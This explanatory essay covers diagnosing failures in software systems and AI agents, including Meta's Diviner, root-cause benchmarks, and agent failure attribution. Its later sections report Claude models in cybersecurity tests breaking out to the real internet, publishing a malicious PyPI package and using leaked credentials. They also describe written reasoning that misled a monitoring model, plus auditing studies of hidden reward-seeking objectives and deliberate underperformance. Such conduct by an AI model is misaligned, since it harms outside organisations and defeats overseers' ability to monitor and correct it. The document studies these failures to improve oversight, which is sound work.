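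Diviner investigates incidents but can't carry out repairs. A lead agent plans the investigation and gives each question to a separate worker agent. The plan starts from a procedure that Meta's engineers wrote for that type of incident, along with summaries of similar past incidents. Diviner can draw hypotheses from past incidents, but it needs current evidence to support them. It marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved, and links it to the observations behind that verdict. A reviewing agent then checks the proposed conclusion and sends unsupported claims back for another test. If time runs out, Diviner reports what it has ruled out and what to test next.

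Diviner identified the exact cause in 45 per cent of scored cases and correctly narrowed the search to a subsystem or a type of mechanism in 60 per cent. The scores cover only incidents whose cause engineers later reliably established. Unexplained incidents are probably harder than average, so Diviner's success rate over all incidents may be lower.

Diviner's results also varied by cause. It found the exact cause in 55 per cent of infrastructure, hardware and network failures, but in only 25 per cent of failures that came from experiments with new features. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low accuracy in the weak categories partly to missing evidence, such as a record of which users were in which experiment. A model cannot make up for missing evidence by reading faster. With only the shop's log, neither an AI agent nor an engineer could tell whether the receiving program had crashed or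 the return link had broken.

Diviner took a median of about 15 minutes to reach a conclusion. In a more recent group of about 100 incidents, the median time to a first useful hypothesis was seven minutes. Meta has also begun running Diviner at early warning signs, before a problem is serious enough to call in people, which typically makes its findings available about half an hour sooner.

A diagnosis within fifteen minutes would have been very fast at NATS but far too slow at Knight Capital or on the Iberian grid. Failures like the last two still need an automatic response that doesn't wait for a diagnosis.

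### Did Diviner shorten the incidents?

Incidents took about 52 per cent less time from detection to mitigation when responders had Diviner's help than when they didn't. Nobody assigned incidents to Diviner at random, however, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may have differed in the mix of incidents, in staffing or in how well teams could observe their systems.

A difference in the mix of routine and hard incidents could by itself produce a drop this large. Suppose routine incidents take 20 minutes to mitigate and hard ones take 100, with or without Diviner. If three-quarters of the assisted incidents are routine, the assisted group averages 40 minutes. If only a quarter of the unassisted incidents are routine, that group averages 80. Diviner would then seem to halve the time even though it had no effect. If responders used Diviner mainly for hard incidents, the comparison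 could instead make it look worse than it is.

Mitigation time also includes coordination and repair. If diagnosis takes half of the total time, even an instant and perfect diagnosis could only halve the total. A 52 per cent drop is therefore surprisingly large for a tool that finds the exact cause in fewer than half of cases, unless it also saves time elsewhere, for instance by showing which team to call.

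Teams whose engineers had not written procedures for Diviner saw a reduction of only 0 to 10 per cent. The procedures may make Diviner much better, but teams that write good procedures may also be better organised, and writing them may help the engineers directly.

Ghosh and colleagues ran one controlled comparison, in which Claude investigated the same past incidents with and without Diviner's harness. With the harness, Claude's average score for exact causes was 11 percentage points higher, and its runs took about half as long. This is good evidence that the harness helps the model, but the comparison didn't measure whether responders end incidents sooner. To test that, Meta could run Diviner on every incident and show its findings to responders in a randomly chosen half.

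### Scores on public tests

Public benchmarks let researchers test AI systems on the same failures, with known answers. When OpenRCA, one of the best-known benchmarks, appeared in 2025, the best model solved about 11 per cent of its cases. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes OpenRCA's 335 cases, in which a model may have to identify the reason for a failure and its starting time as well as the faulty component.

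Models have improved greatly since then. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), Bi, Zhang and colleagues pooled 90 cases from eight collections, including both versions of OpenRCA and IBM's ITBench. They compared agents that specialists had designed for root cause analysis with simple harnesses that let the model decide what to examine. On three mid-priced models, the simple harnesses named the right component first in 65 to 77 per cent of cases, and the specialised agents in 16 to 53 per cent. Statistical methods without a language model did so in 6 to 39 per cent.

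The specialised agents did worse partly because their designers had fixed the steps in advance. One of them saw the logs only if the procedure it had selected included a log check. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) found the same pattern. Three open-ended agents scored 78 to 80 per cent, and every agent built for the task scored lower. Diviner, by contrast, benefits from written procedures, but its lead agent can depart from them when the evidence points elsewhere, and they contain local knowledge that a general model lacks.

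Two other tests are harder. In ITBench-AA, a version of ITBench run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, a model has to name every component that contributed to the failure and loses marks for naming any that didn't. The company's *ITBench-AA* (2026) reported in May that the leading models scored below 50 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol currently leads the company's *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. *SREGym* tests models on a running system instead of saved records.

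| Test | What counts as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues, 90 recorded cases | The first answer names the faulty component | 74–87% for simple harnesses with three stronger models |
| Artificial Analysis, ITBench-AA | The answer names all the contributing components, with few wrong extras | 56.2% for the best model |
| *SREGym*, planted faults in a running system | The agent diagnoses the planted fault | 38.1–72.6%, depending on agent and model |
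| Ghosh and colleagues, real incidents at Meta | The agent identifies the specific mechanism | 45% |

The rows come from different models and failures, so the gaps between them don't measure how much harder one test is than another. The standards also differ, because an agent can name the right component without knowing what went wrong in it. *OOM-RL II* (Liu and Chen, 2026), a study of an automated share-trading system, treats linking a failure to a subsystem and establishing its causal mechanism as separate levels of evidence, and only establishing the mechanism is a full diagnosis.

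Recorded benchmarks also leave out some of the hardest situations. Bi and colleagues excluded cases that had several faults, incomplete data or no visible evidence of the fault. This makes the scoring fair, but engineers still have to diagnose such incidents. At the other extreme, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon earned full marks on *RCA Bench*, a benchmark created by Edge Delta, which sells monitoring software. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) add in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* that an agent's average lead across several systems doesn't show which of those systems it leads on. A company choosing an agent would learn more by testing candidates on the company's own past failures.

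### Using Claude in real incidents

*Can Claude Fix Itself?* is a more personal account by Alex Palcuie, an Anthropic engineer whose job is to keep Claude running. Palcuie now often consults Claude before looking at the dashboards.

On New Year's Eve 2025, requests to one of Anthropic's models began to fail. Claude traced the errors to the code that handles images, then noticed that each failing request contained 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending them. Another query showed that these accounts belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000, nearly all of which had never sent a request. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have reported a software bug and stopped investigating.

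Claude did much worse on a different failure that occurs often. Anthropic's servers keep the intermediate calculations for each conversation in a cache to avoid repeating them. If a server loses its cache, it suddenly has to process many conversations again from the beginning. On a graph, requests roughly double at the moment errors appear. Every time Palcuie showed Claude this pattern, it diagnosed a shortage of capacity and recommended more servers. The real problem was the lost cache, and the extra load was a result of it, as in a retry storm.

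Palcuie corrected Claude six or seven times. Adding the lesson to Claude's instructions helped with lost caches, but Claude still mistook correlation for cause in other situations. Palcuie concluded that Claude is superhuman at gathering evidence but can't yet be trusted to run an incident. Palcuie works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and that makes the criticism somewhat more credible. The talk dates from March 2026, so newer models may do better.

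A different Anthropic team is more enthusiastic. According to its article *Claude on call*, Claude responds first when the system that tests the company's new code breaks down, and posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. The article promotes a product and doesn't report how often that analysis is right.

### Characteristic errors

A common error is to treat a failed query as proof that something didn't happen. Suppose an agent searches for all coffee dispatched between 9:00 and 9:30 and finds nothing. Perhaps no coffee left the warehouse, but the query may also have timed out, or the agent may lack permission to see the records or have used the wrong time zone. Diviner therefore labels every result as data, a valid empty result, a partial result or a failure, and a failed query can't count for or against a hypothesis. People can make a similar mistake, as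 NATS's engineers did when they ruled out a single flight plan as the cause.

Agents can cause such failed queries themselves by overloading the monitoring tools. An engineer might send two queries a minute, while ten worker agents that each send one query a second would send 600 a minute. Monitoring may already be under strain during a failure, and if the agents repeat every query that times out, they can start a retry storm in the tools that responders need. Diviner limits how many workers run at once and how often they may retry.

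An agent can also mistake the effects of its own actions for symptoms. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that tested a connection using the wrong port number. The connection failed, and the agents could then cite the failure as evidence of a fault in the system.

Many wrong diagnoses come from stopping too early. Some agents in *Cloud-OpsBench* settled on one abnormal service and never tested another explanation. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) found that fixing on an early theory and selecting evidence arbitrarily both strongly predicted a wrong answer. Every agent also diagnosed fewer faults when the *SREGym* testers added unrelated disturbances. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't explain the disturbance the agent was pursuing.

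A person's guess about the cause can also mislead an AI system. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 past software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. In one, a truck sometimes drove onto a forbidden edge. The person who reported it had seen the truck briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control. A single agent that read the report produced three hypotheses, all about speed control. The actual cause was that exceeding the limit had switched off the search for dangerous ground.

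Seegers and colleagues also built a system of several agents and showed the reporter's theory to only one of them. In one failure, an agent that hadn't seen the theory found the real cause, although the system ranked that cause third. In another, only the agent that had seen the theory found the right answer, so showing the theory to one agent was better than discarding it.

Sometimes an agent gives the right answer for bad reasons. According to *DataTrace* (2026), the second version of OpenRCA found that many correct answers weren't properly supported by the evidence. A benchmark that scores only the answer gives full marks to a correct guess, but a responder can't tell whether a guess is correct.

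### Checking a machine's diagnosis

If people have to check the agent's answer, the agent saves time only when checking is much quicker than diagnosing. Suppose an engineer needs an hour to diagnose a failure alone, and the agent is right 45 per cent of the time. If checking takes 10 minutes and the engineer starts over after a wrong answer, diagnosis takes an average of 10 + 0.55 × 60 = 43 minutes. If checking takes 30 minutes, the average rises to 63 minutes, longer than working alone. The agent saves time in this example only if checking takes less than 27 minutes. This assumes that the engineer always recognises a wrong answer and learns nothing useful from it.

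In one of Bi and colleagues' cases, a model named the inventory service as the cause of a failure and cited a log line, "Connection refused", which had appeared 43 times before the failure and 609 times during it. An engineer can confirm those counts in a minute, but ruling out other explanations for them takes longer, because the engineer also needs to know which alternatives the model considered and whether it rejected them for good reasons.

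*JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has to show how it reaches a diagnosis. The system divides each hypothesis into claims that evidence could confirm or contradict. For example, if the hypothesis is that the warehouse's program crashed, one claim is that no coffee left after the crash. Specialist agents judge whether the evidence supports each claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. The system ranks each hypothesis by its supporting judgements minus its contradicting ones. It then reports the leading explanation, its rivals, any unresolved conflicts and the next checks to make. It can also report that it needs more evidence or has stalled.

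On 66 real incidents, requiring this justification raised the average score for the final answer from 51.0 to 57.7 and for the process from 44.0 to 50.5. The system finished 62 cases instead of 65, and its average time per case rose from about five minutes to nearly eight. The better answers seem worth the extra time and the few unfinished cases, although the scores rate only the reports and don't measure how quickly or accurately an engineer could check them.

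The Volvo trial shows how hard it can be to check the agents' diagnoses. Two engineers who worked on the trucks' driving software independently judged the agents' top three hypotheses for each of the 12 failures. One engineer accepted at least one hypothesis for nine of the failures, while the other did so for four. Both had been given the correct repair, which a responder never has during a live incident. In three failures, the agents named the right part of the code, but neither engineer accepted their explanation of the fault.

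The engineers agreed more about the timeline of events the agents assembled. Each thought the timeline narrowed the search to the right area or better in nine of the 12 failures, and neither ever found it misleading. An engineer may therefore get more reliable help from the evidence an agent gathers than from the cause it names.

Knowing the particular system also helps people check an AI's proposals. Liu and Chen describe an AI critic that proposed changing a date setting in their trading system. The change looked sensible, but in the mode the system was using, that setting didn't control the relevant period. The people running the system skipped the change. An engineer who is out of practice at diagnosing failures might be less likely to notice such a mistake.

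The most direct test would be to time engineers on the same incidents, with some starting from an agent's diagnosis and others from scratch, and to deliberately include some wrong diagnoses. Neither the Diviner evaluation nor the Volvo trial did this.

### Should agents respond first?

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, the software engineer Boris Tane (2026) argues that AI agents should replace people as first responders. He says companies limit their alerts because each one may wake an engineer. Agents don't need sleep, so they could investigate thousands of weak signals, such as a service that has become 3 per cent slower. They would fix what they could and call an engineer only for new problems, with the evidence already gathered. Tane is building a company on this idea.

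Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some companies to use AI agents to diagnose failures and thinks the agents will fix many of them. He worries that when agents can't fix a failure, they may attempt a repair that makes it worse, try again, and call people only after several attempts, or not at all. People would then have to understand the original failure and everything the agents had done to the system, perhaps while the agents were still changing it.

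Hochstein's scenario is a forecast, but Knight's technicians and Amazon's automatic safeguard have already made failures worse in similar ways without AI.

Tane's plan depends on agents recognising when a failure is new to them, and they don't seem to do this reliably. Claude produced a confident explanation each time Anthropic lost a cache, so it would have had no reason to call anyone. JustDiag, which was designed to report uncertainty, still marked 61 of its 66 cases as fully resolved. Its answers scored 57.7 on average, so some of those diagnoses were presumably incomplete or wrong.

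The deployments at Meta and Anthropic test only part of Tane's plan. Diviner leaves all repairs to people. On the Anthropic team, Claude usually proposes a code change that an engineer reviews, although a separate agent can expand or withdraw a new feature by itself during a gradual rollout. Withdrawing a feature is easy to reverse, so it is a sensible action to automate first.

Being able to undo a repair partly addresses Hochstein's concern. In *SREGym*, the agent with the highest repair rate undid a failed attempt before trying another. But nobody can undo a completed trade or recover a log that a restart has erased. An agent that makes three ten-minute attempts before calling anyone also delays human help by half an hour, so if harm grows quickly, it should call a person when it starts work.

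Tane suggests a trial in which a company gives an agent read-only access and, for two weeks, has it investigate one noisy alert each time it fires, before any engineer looks. The company counts how often the engineers conclude something the agent didn't. This would show how the agent handles routine alerts, but it would rarely test the agent on new kinds of failure, which are what worry Hochstein. If a service has ten of these a year, two weeks will probably pass without one.

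## Diagnosing failures of AI models and agents

Engineers have less to inspect when the failed part is an AI model than when it is ordinary software. The engineer in the coffee case could identify a missing check and add it. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's answers are mostly good. Nobody writes the rule behind a particular answer, so there may be no line of code to repair.

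A language model can produce different outputs from the same input. At each step of an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and other software picks one partly at random. An engineer who reruns a failed task once and gets a good answer has therefore learned very little about the failure.

Knowing how people behave doesn't help much in diagnosing an agent's failures either. Hochstein points out that engineers can usually predict what a colleague will do, but agents pursue goals in ways a person wouldn't. He expects the behaviour of more capable models to be even harder to reason about.

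### One wrong refund, four possible causes

Suppose a shop sells espresso machines online and has an agent handle refunds. The shop allows refunds for 30 days after purchase. A customer who bought a machine 45 days ago asks for a refund, complains when the agent hesitates, and gets £400 back.

When an AI agent issues a refund that looks wrong, an engineer should first check that it was wrong, because a manager may have approved an exception. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out mistakes in the evaluation and the environment before blaming an agent. If the refund was wrong, the cause could be the model's training, its instructions, its tools or the serving software, which runs the model and returns its answers.

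| Layer | Possible fault | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model has learned to give in to customers who complain | Remove the complaint and run the task again; give the original task to a different model |
| Instructions | The shop told the agent to refund "recent" purchases and never mentioned 30 days | State the limit and run the task again |
| Tools | The order look-up returned the delivery date, 20 days ago, instead of the purchase date | Compare the reply with the order database, correct it and run the task again |
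| Serving software | The software cut off the start of a long conversation, including the refund policy | Compare the text the shop sent with the text the model received; run the task on servers known to work |

This is differential testing, in which the engineer changes one thing and checks whether the failure changes with it. Because outputs vary between runs, each test needs many runs. Suppose the original task ends in a wrong refund in 30 of 100 runs. If stating the limit reduces that to 25, chance could easily explain the difference, but a drop to 2 would be strong evidence that stating the limit helps. Even if none of 100 runs ended in a wrong refund, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, which could be expensive for a busy shop.

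Even a clear result can mislead people about why a model failed. If stating the limit stops the wrong refunds, they would not have happened without the vague instruction. But they might not have happened without the model's habit of giving in to complaints either, and that habit will cause trouble again wherever another instruction is vague.

Training is the hardest cause of failure to test. Engineers can't remove one thing a finished model has learned, and a company that rents a model can't retrain it. So they tend to blame training after ruling out everything else, which is weak evidence if they missed another cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises recording the whole chain of causes instead of choosing one category. If the records don't show where the failure began, the investigator should leave the question open and state which observation is missing.

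All of these tests require a record of the exact text the model received, the tools' replies, the model's version and which server ran it. The agent's own explanation can't replace this record, because a model's written reasoning is an incomplete account of how it reached an answer.

### Three bugs that made Claude worse

In August 2025 some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problem to three separate faults in the serving software, although it had looked like a change in the model.

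| Fault | Began | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| A wrong setting sometimes made unlikely tokens probable | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| New code exposed a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip | 25–26 August | The likeliest token sometimes disappeared from consideration | 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Claude Opus 3 |

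Users noticed the faults before Anthropic's tests detected them. The first complaints came in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault appeared, Anthropic wrote in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes.

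The first fault initially sent only 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, so a test could miss it. Suppose Claude normally answers 90 per cent of test questions correctly, but only 70 per cent of those that go to the wrong servers. On a test of 1,000 questions, the fault would reduce the number of correct answers by one or two, while chance alone typically changes it by about nine.

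On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault much worse. In the worst hour, two days later, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. In the same imaginary test, that would mean 32 fewer correct answers. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, but Anthropic's engineers didn't immediately connect the two.

The engineers had benchmark scores, spot checks and users' reports to work from. The benchmarks didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited the engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports didn't indicate a single cause.

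The compiler bug was a Heisenbug of the kind Gray described. It appeared or disappeared depending on what other operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software occasionally dropped the most likely token, and added a workaround. By August 2025 engineers had traced the problem to calculations at different levels of numerical precision, which could give different results for which token was most likely. They corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround. Their diagnosis was correct but incomplete. The workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug, so removing it helped to cause a later failure.

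Anthropic never established everything the compiler bug had affected. It believed the bug had affected some Sonnet 4 requests but couldn't reproduce the problem on that model, and withdrew the new code from it as a precaution. For Opus 3, it acted on complaints consistent with the bug. Both decisions were sensible mitigation, but neither proves that the bug had affected those models.

### When Claude entered real systems

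The 2025 faults did not change the model itself. In a later investigation, Anthropic had to work out why models had chosen to do something harmful, and it changed its answer within weeks.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later and had found three incidents by the following day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

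In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that the first search had missed. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. Anthropic had the records, but the oldest incident went unnoticed for about seven months because nobody had looked for it.

In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

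On 30 July Anthropic judged that the first three incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model behaves in ways its developers don't want. Mythos 5 and an internal research model had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that the models believed this.

About six weeks later, Anthropic published a longer assessment and said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It now found two kinds of misalignment: the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they kept pursuing the task even when they might do harm.

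In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output that the model had received from its tools during the incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted its evidence that way in only about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, so neither missing information nor lack of ability explains the mistake.

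Anthropic also applied differential testing to an agent's whole situation by editing the transcripts and restarting the models many times from the edited point.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | At one key point it mentioned this possibility in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but acted much as before |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route |
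| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing a long-established business | It acted against the target in about 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target forbidding access | About 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A firmer prohibition from the operator | 0% |

The results show two failures that look alike but have different causes. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real but treated its actions as permitted, so making permission clearer helped. Mythos 5 usually carried on unless the evidence was unmistakable. A developer who treated both as the same fault could easily choose a fix that worked for only one model.

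Rerunning the transcripts also corrected an encouraging conclusion. The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, and in July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign about newer models. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs, so the original outcome may have been mostly luck.

Asking the models for explanations was less dependable. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when told the answers were private, but in 13 per cent otherwise. Its written reasoning also misled a Claude model that monitored its actions. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

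Anthropic looked for causes in training by further training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 on a wider range of tasks meant to teach appropriate limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this version averaged 2.8 and the released model 4.1. Anthropic had left some early tasks of this kind out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

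This is good evidence that the omission contributed, but Anthropic found no single root cause and doesn't fully understand why the bias was so strong in Mythos 5. The instructions also contributed because they never said which systems were off limits, and Anthropic thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Much of the assessment depended on judgement. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something and how far to trust its account of its reasoning. They used other AI models to classify many outputs and couldn't check them all. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to transcripts and staff for its own investigation. This access matters because few outsiders could repeat the experiments, especially those on training.

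### Naming the agent and the step

Developers often have several agents work together, and when the group fails, they want to know which agent went wrong and when. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) created a test of this called Who&When, which contains 184 logs of failed tasks. The right answer is the earliest "decisive error", a mistake such that correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, assuming the later steps adjusted to the correction.

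This resembles the but-for test, though three experts had to apply it by reading the logs. This took them 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per log, and they were initially unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers. Some of the "correct" answers in the test are therefore judgements that careful people might dispute.

The original results were poor. GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases when it read the whole log at once. It named the exact step in 14.2 per cent of cases at best, when it read the log one step at a time. Guessing the step at random would average 11.6 per cent, calculated the same way.

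Newer models do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 with two methods, one that reads the log a step at a time and one that represents how steps influence one another. In the table, short logs have at most 10 steps and the others have up to 130.

| Method, without the correct answer to the task | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, longer logs | Right step, longer logs |
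|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Opus 5, one step at a time | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| Opus 5 with influence graphs | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Most of the improvement on the longer logs came with the better model. There are only 58 longer logs, so the graphs' advantage in finding the step amounts to two logs. Even the best result is wrong about the exact step in seven in ten of the longer logs, and engineers will often have to diagnose failures with logs that long.

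An approximate answer can still narrow the search. When GPT-4o read a whole log, it picked a step within five of the correct one in 43 per cent of the longer logs. Zhang and colleagues also found that all their methods correctly identified the agent most often at fault across those logs. That could help a developer decide which agent to improve, but it doesn't explain any individual failure.

Tarantula, the debugging tool that Parnin and Orso tested, compares failed runs with successful ones. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) adapted this approach to agents. Its method found the right agent in 57.6 per cent of Who&When cases and the right action in 29.4 per cent, better than the twelve methods it was compared with. A version that used Tarantula's own formula did worst, partly because the formula requires successful runs and some tasks had none.

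A larger successor, Who&When Pro, avoids the uncertain labels. Its creators inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so they knew which step had caused each failure (*ReCast*, 2026).

The inserted errors left traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a simple classifier reading the text of one step at a time could identify the faulty step in 95 to 100 per cent of runs from two of the agent systems. In one of those systems, no written reasoning followed the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7 per cent of the time. A high score on such runs may show only that a program can spot the tampering. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the benchmark's single-agent runs because scores on them are already close to the maximum.

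Inserted errors are more useful for comparing which parts of a diagnosis are right. *VERSE* (2026) inserted single faults into successful runs and had a model diagnose them. The model identified the kind of fault far more reliably than its location. If the fault was a deleted edit, for example, the model usually placed it at the next message, where the edit's absence first showed. The model's confidence was informative when it was high. It was above 0.85 for 45 per cent of the runs, and 95 per cent of those diagnoses were right.

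Cook's objection to naming a single root cause applies to agents too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites two studies for the view that labeling a single step as the faulty one is often ill-posed.

### Searching for a planted flaw

A log may show what an agent did but not what goals it learned in training. Researchers use auditing games to test whether people can discover those goals. In these games, one team plants a flaw in a model and others search for it.

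*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known auditing game. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it predicted would earn a high score from the programs that grade models during training, even if users wouldn't want it. For example, it often added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, did not.

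Four teams and one model are too few to show which kind of access mattered most. But the result suggests that a company using another developer's model may be unable to diagnose a fault in the model's training, even if the developer could.

A later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), was harder. Some of the models had learned to underperform on purpose, and the investigators couldn't reliably tell them from honest but weaker models. A little more training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

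Newer tools may reduce the need for training data. As a model works, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild them from the description alone. The rebuilding works only if the description contains a lot of information about the activations.

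AI agents with this tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The tool also helped auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 find cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so.

But the descriptions can be wrong, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful explanations. When Anthropic used the tool on the Mythos 5 transcript, the descriptions suggested that the surroundings were real in 19 per cent of the 234 actions where the model called them simulated. Anthropic treated this as weak evidence and relied more on the other experiments.

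As in most troubleshooting experiments, all these investigators knew that there was something to look for.

### Whether explanations help people

A tool can produce a convincing explanation that doesn't help anybody find a fault. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) tested this using programs that recognise dog breeds in photographs. Some were defective, for example because their training photographs had wrong labels. Participants saw each program's answers, with the parts of the photograph that had most influenced each answer highlighted. They failed to identify the defective programs from the highlighting and relied mainly on whether the answers were right.

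In a second paper, *Post hoc Explanations May be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers to depend on irrelevant clues. Three types of explanation were poor at revealing a clue that the user didn't already suspect, especially one that was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some explanations also pointed to an irrelevant clue when the classifier wasn't using it.

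The earlier studies used image classifiers and explanations much cruder than descriptions in words, so their results may not carry over to language models. But the more recent successes don't show whether people can diagnose a model's failures, because the investigators on Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' benchmark were AI agents.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, once seemed to offer a more complete answer. If researchers could break a model into understandable parts and say how they fit together, an engineer might trace a wrong refund through the model much as through ordinary code. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that this is no longer the main focus of Anthropic's team, because a complete account has proved difficult and safety work needs help sooner. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A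 Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Anthropic's team now focuses on work likely to be useful within about 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misbehaviour that models don't mention in their reasoning. Detecting such misbehaviour is becoming more urgent because, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves investigators with less to read.

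Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For now, an investigator can treat their output as a hypothesis, then edit the transcript and rerun the model to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

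## The case for human fallback

Arguments for keeping people in reserve usually have the same form:

1. Automated systems will sometimes fail in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. Their automatic backups may share the fault.
3. People fail in different ways from machines.
4. Organisations should therefore keep people able to take over.

These premises are not enough to support the conclusion, because people who fail in entirely different ways from a machine may still be too slow or too few to help. The premises are also more convincing for some of a fallback's four jobs than for others.

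| Job | If nobody foresaw the failure | Might an automatic backup share the fault? | Do people fail differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | People can still stop it | Less likely, because a device that only stops things can be simple | Partly, though they may not notice the failure or may hesitate |
| Do the work by hand | People can still do it if they have the right data | Likely, if the backup runs the same software | Mostly, though out-of-date records mislead them too |
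| Diagnose the failure | Much harder | Likely, if the diagnostic tools depend on the failed system | Only partly, because they read the same instruments |
| Decide on a restart | Hard, because it depends on the diagnosis | Likely, if the backup relies on the same health checks | Only partly, for the same reason |

### How well the premises hold

The premise about unforeseen failures is the best supported of the three. NATS's system processed 15 million flight plans before one stopped it. Machines with parts that learn from data are even harder to check in advance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that design, testing or mathematical verification alone cannot guarantee that such a machine will encounter only behaviour its makers anticipated.

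Adding safeguards helps less when a shared fault can make them fail together. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten would fail together only once in ten billion times if the failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always coincided, which is no better than having a single safeguard.

Most real backups fall in between. Suppose a system and its backup are each down on one day in 100, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause. Both are then down on about one day in 925, compared with one in 10,000 if their failures were independent. Adding people who cope only half the time, but whose failures are independent of the machines', reduces this to about one day in 1,850. An unreliable human fallback can therefore be worth having, provided it is independent.

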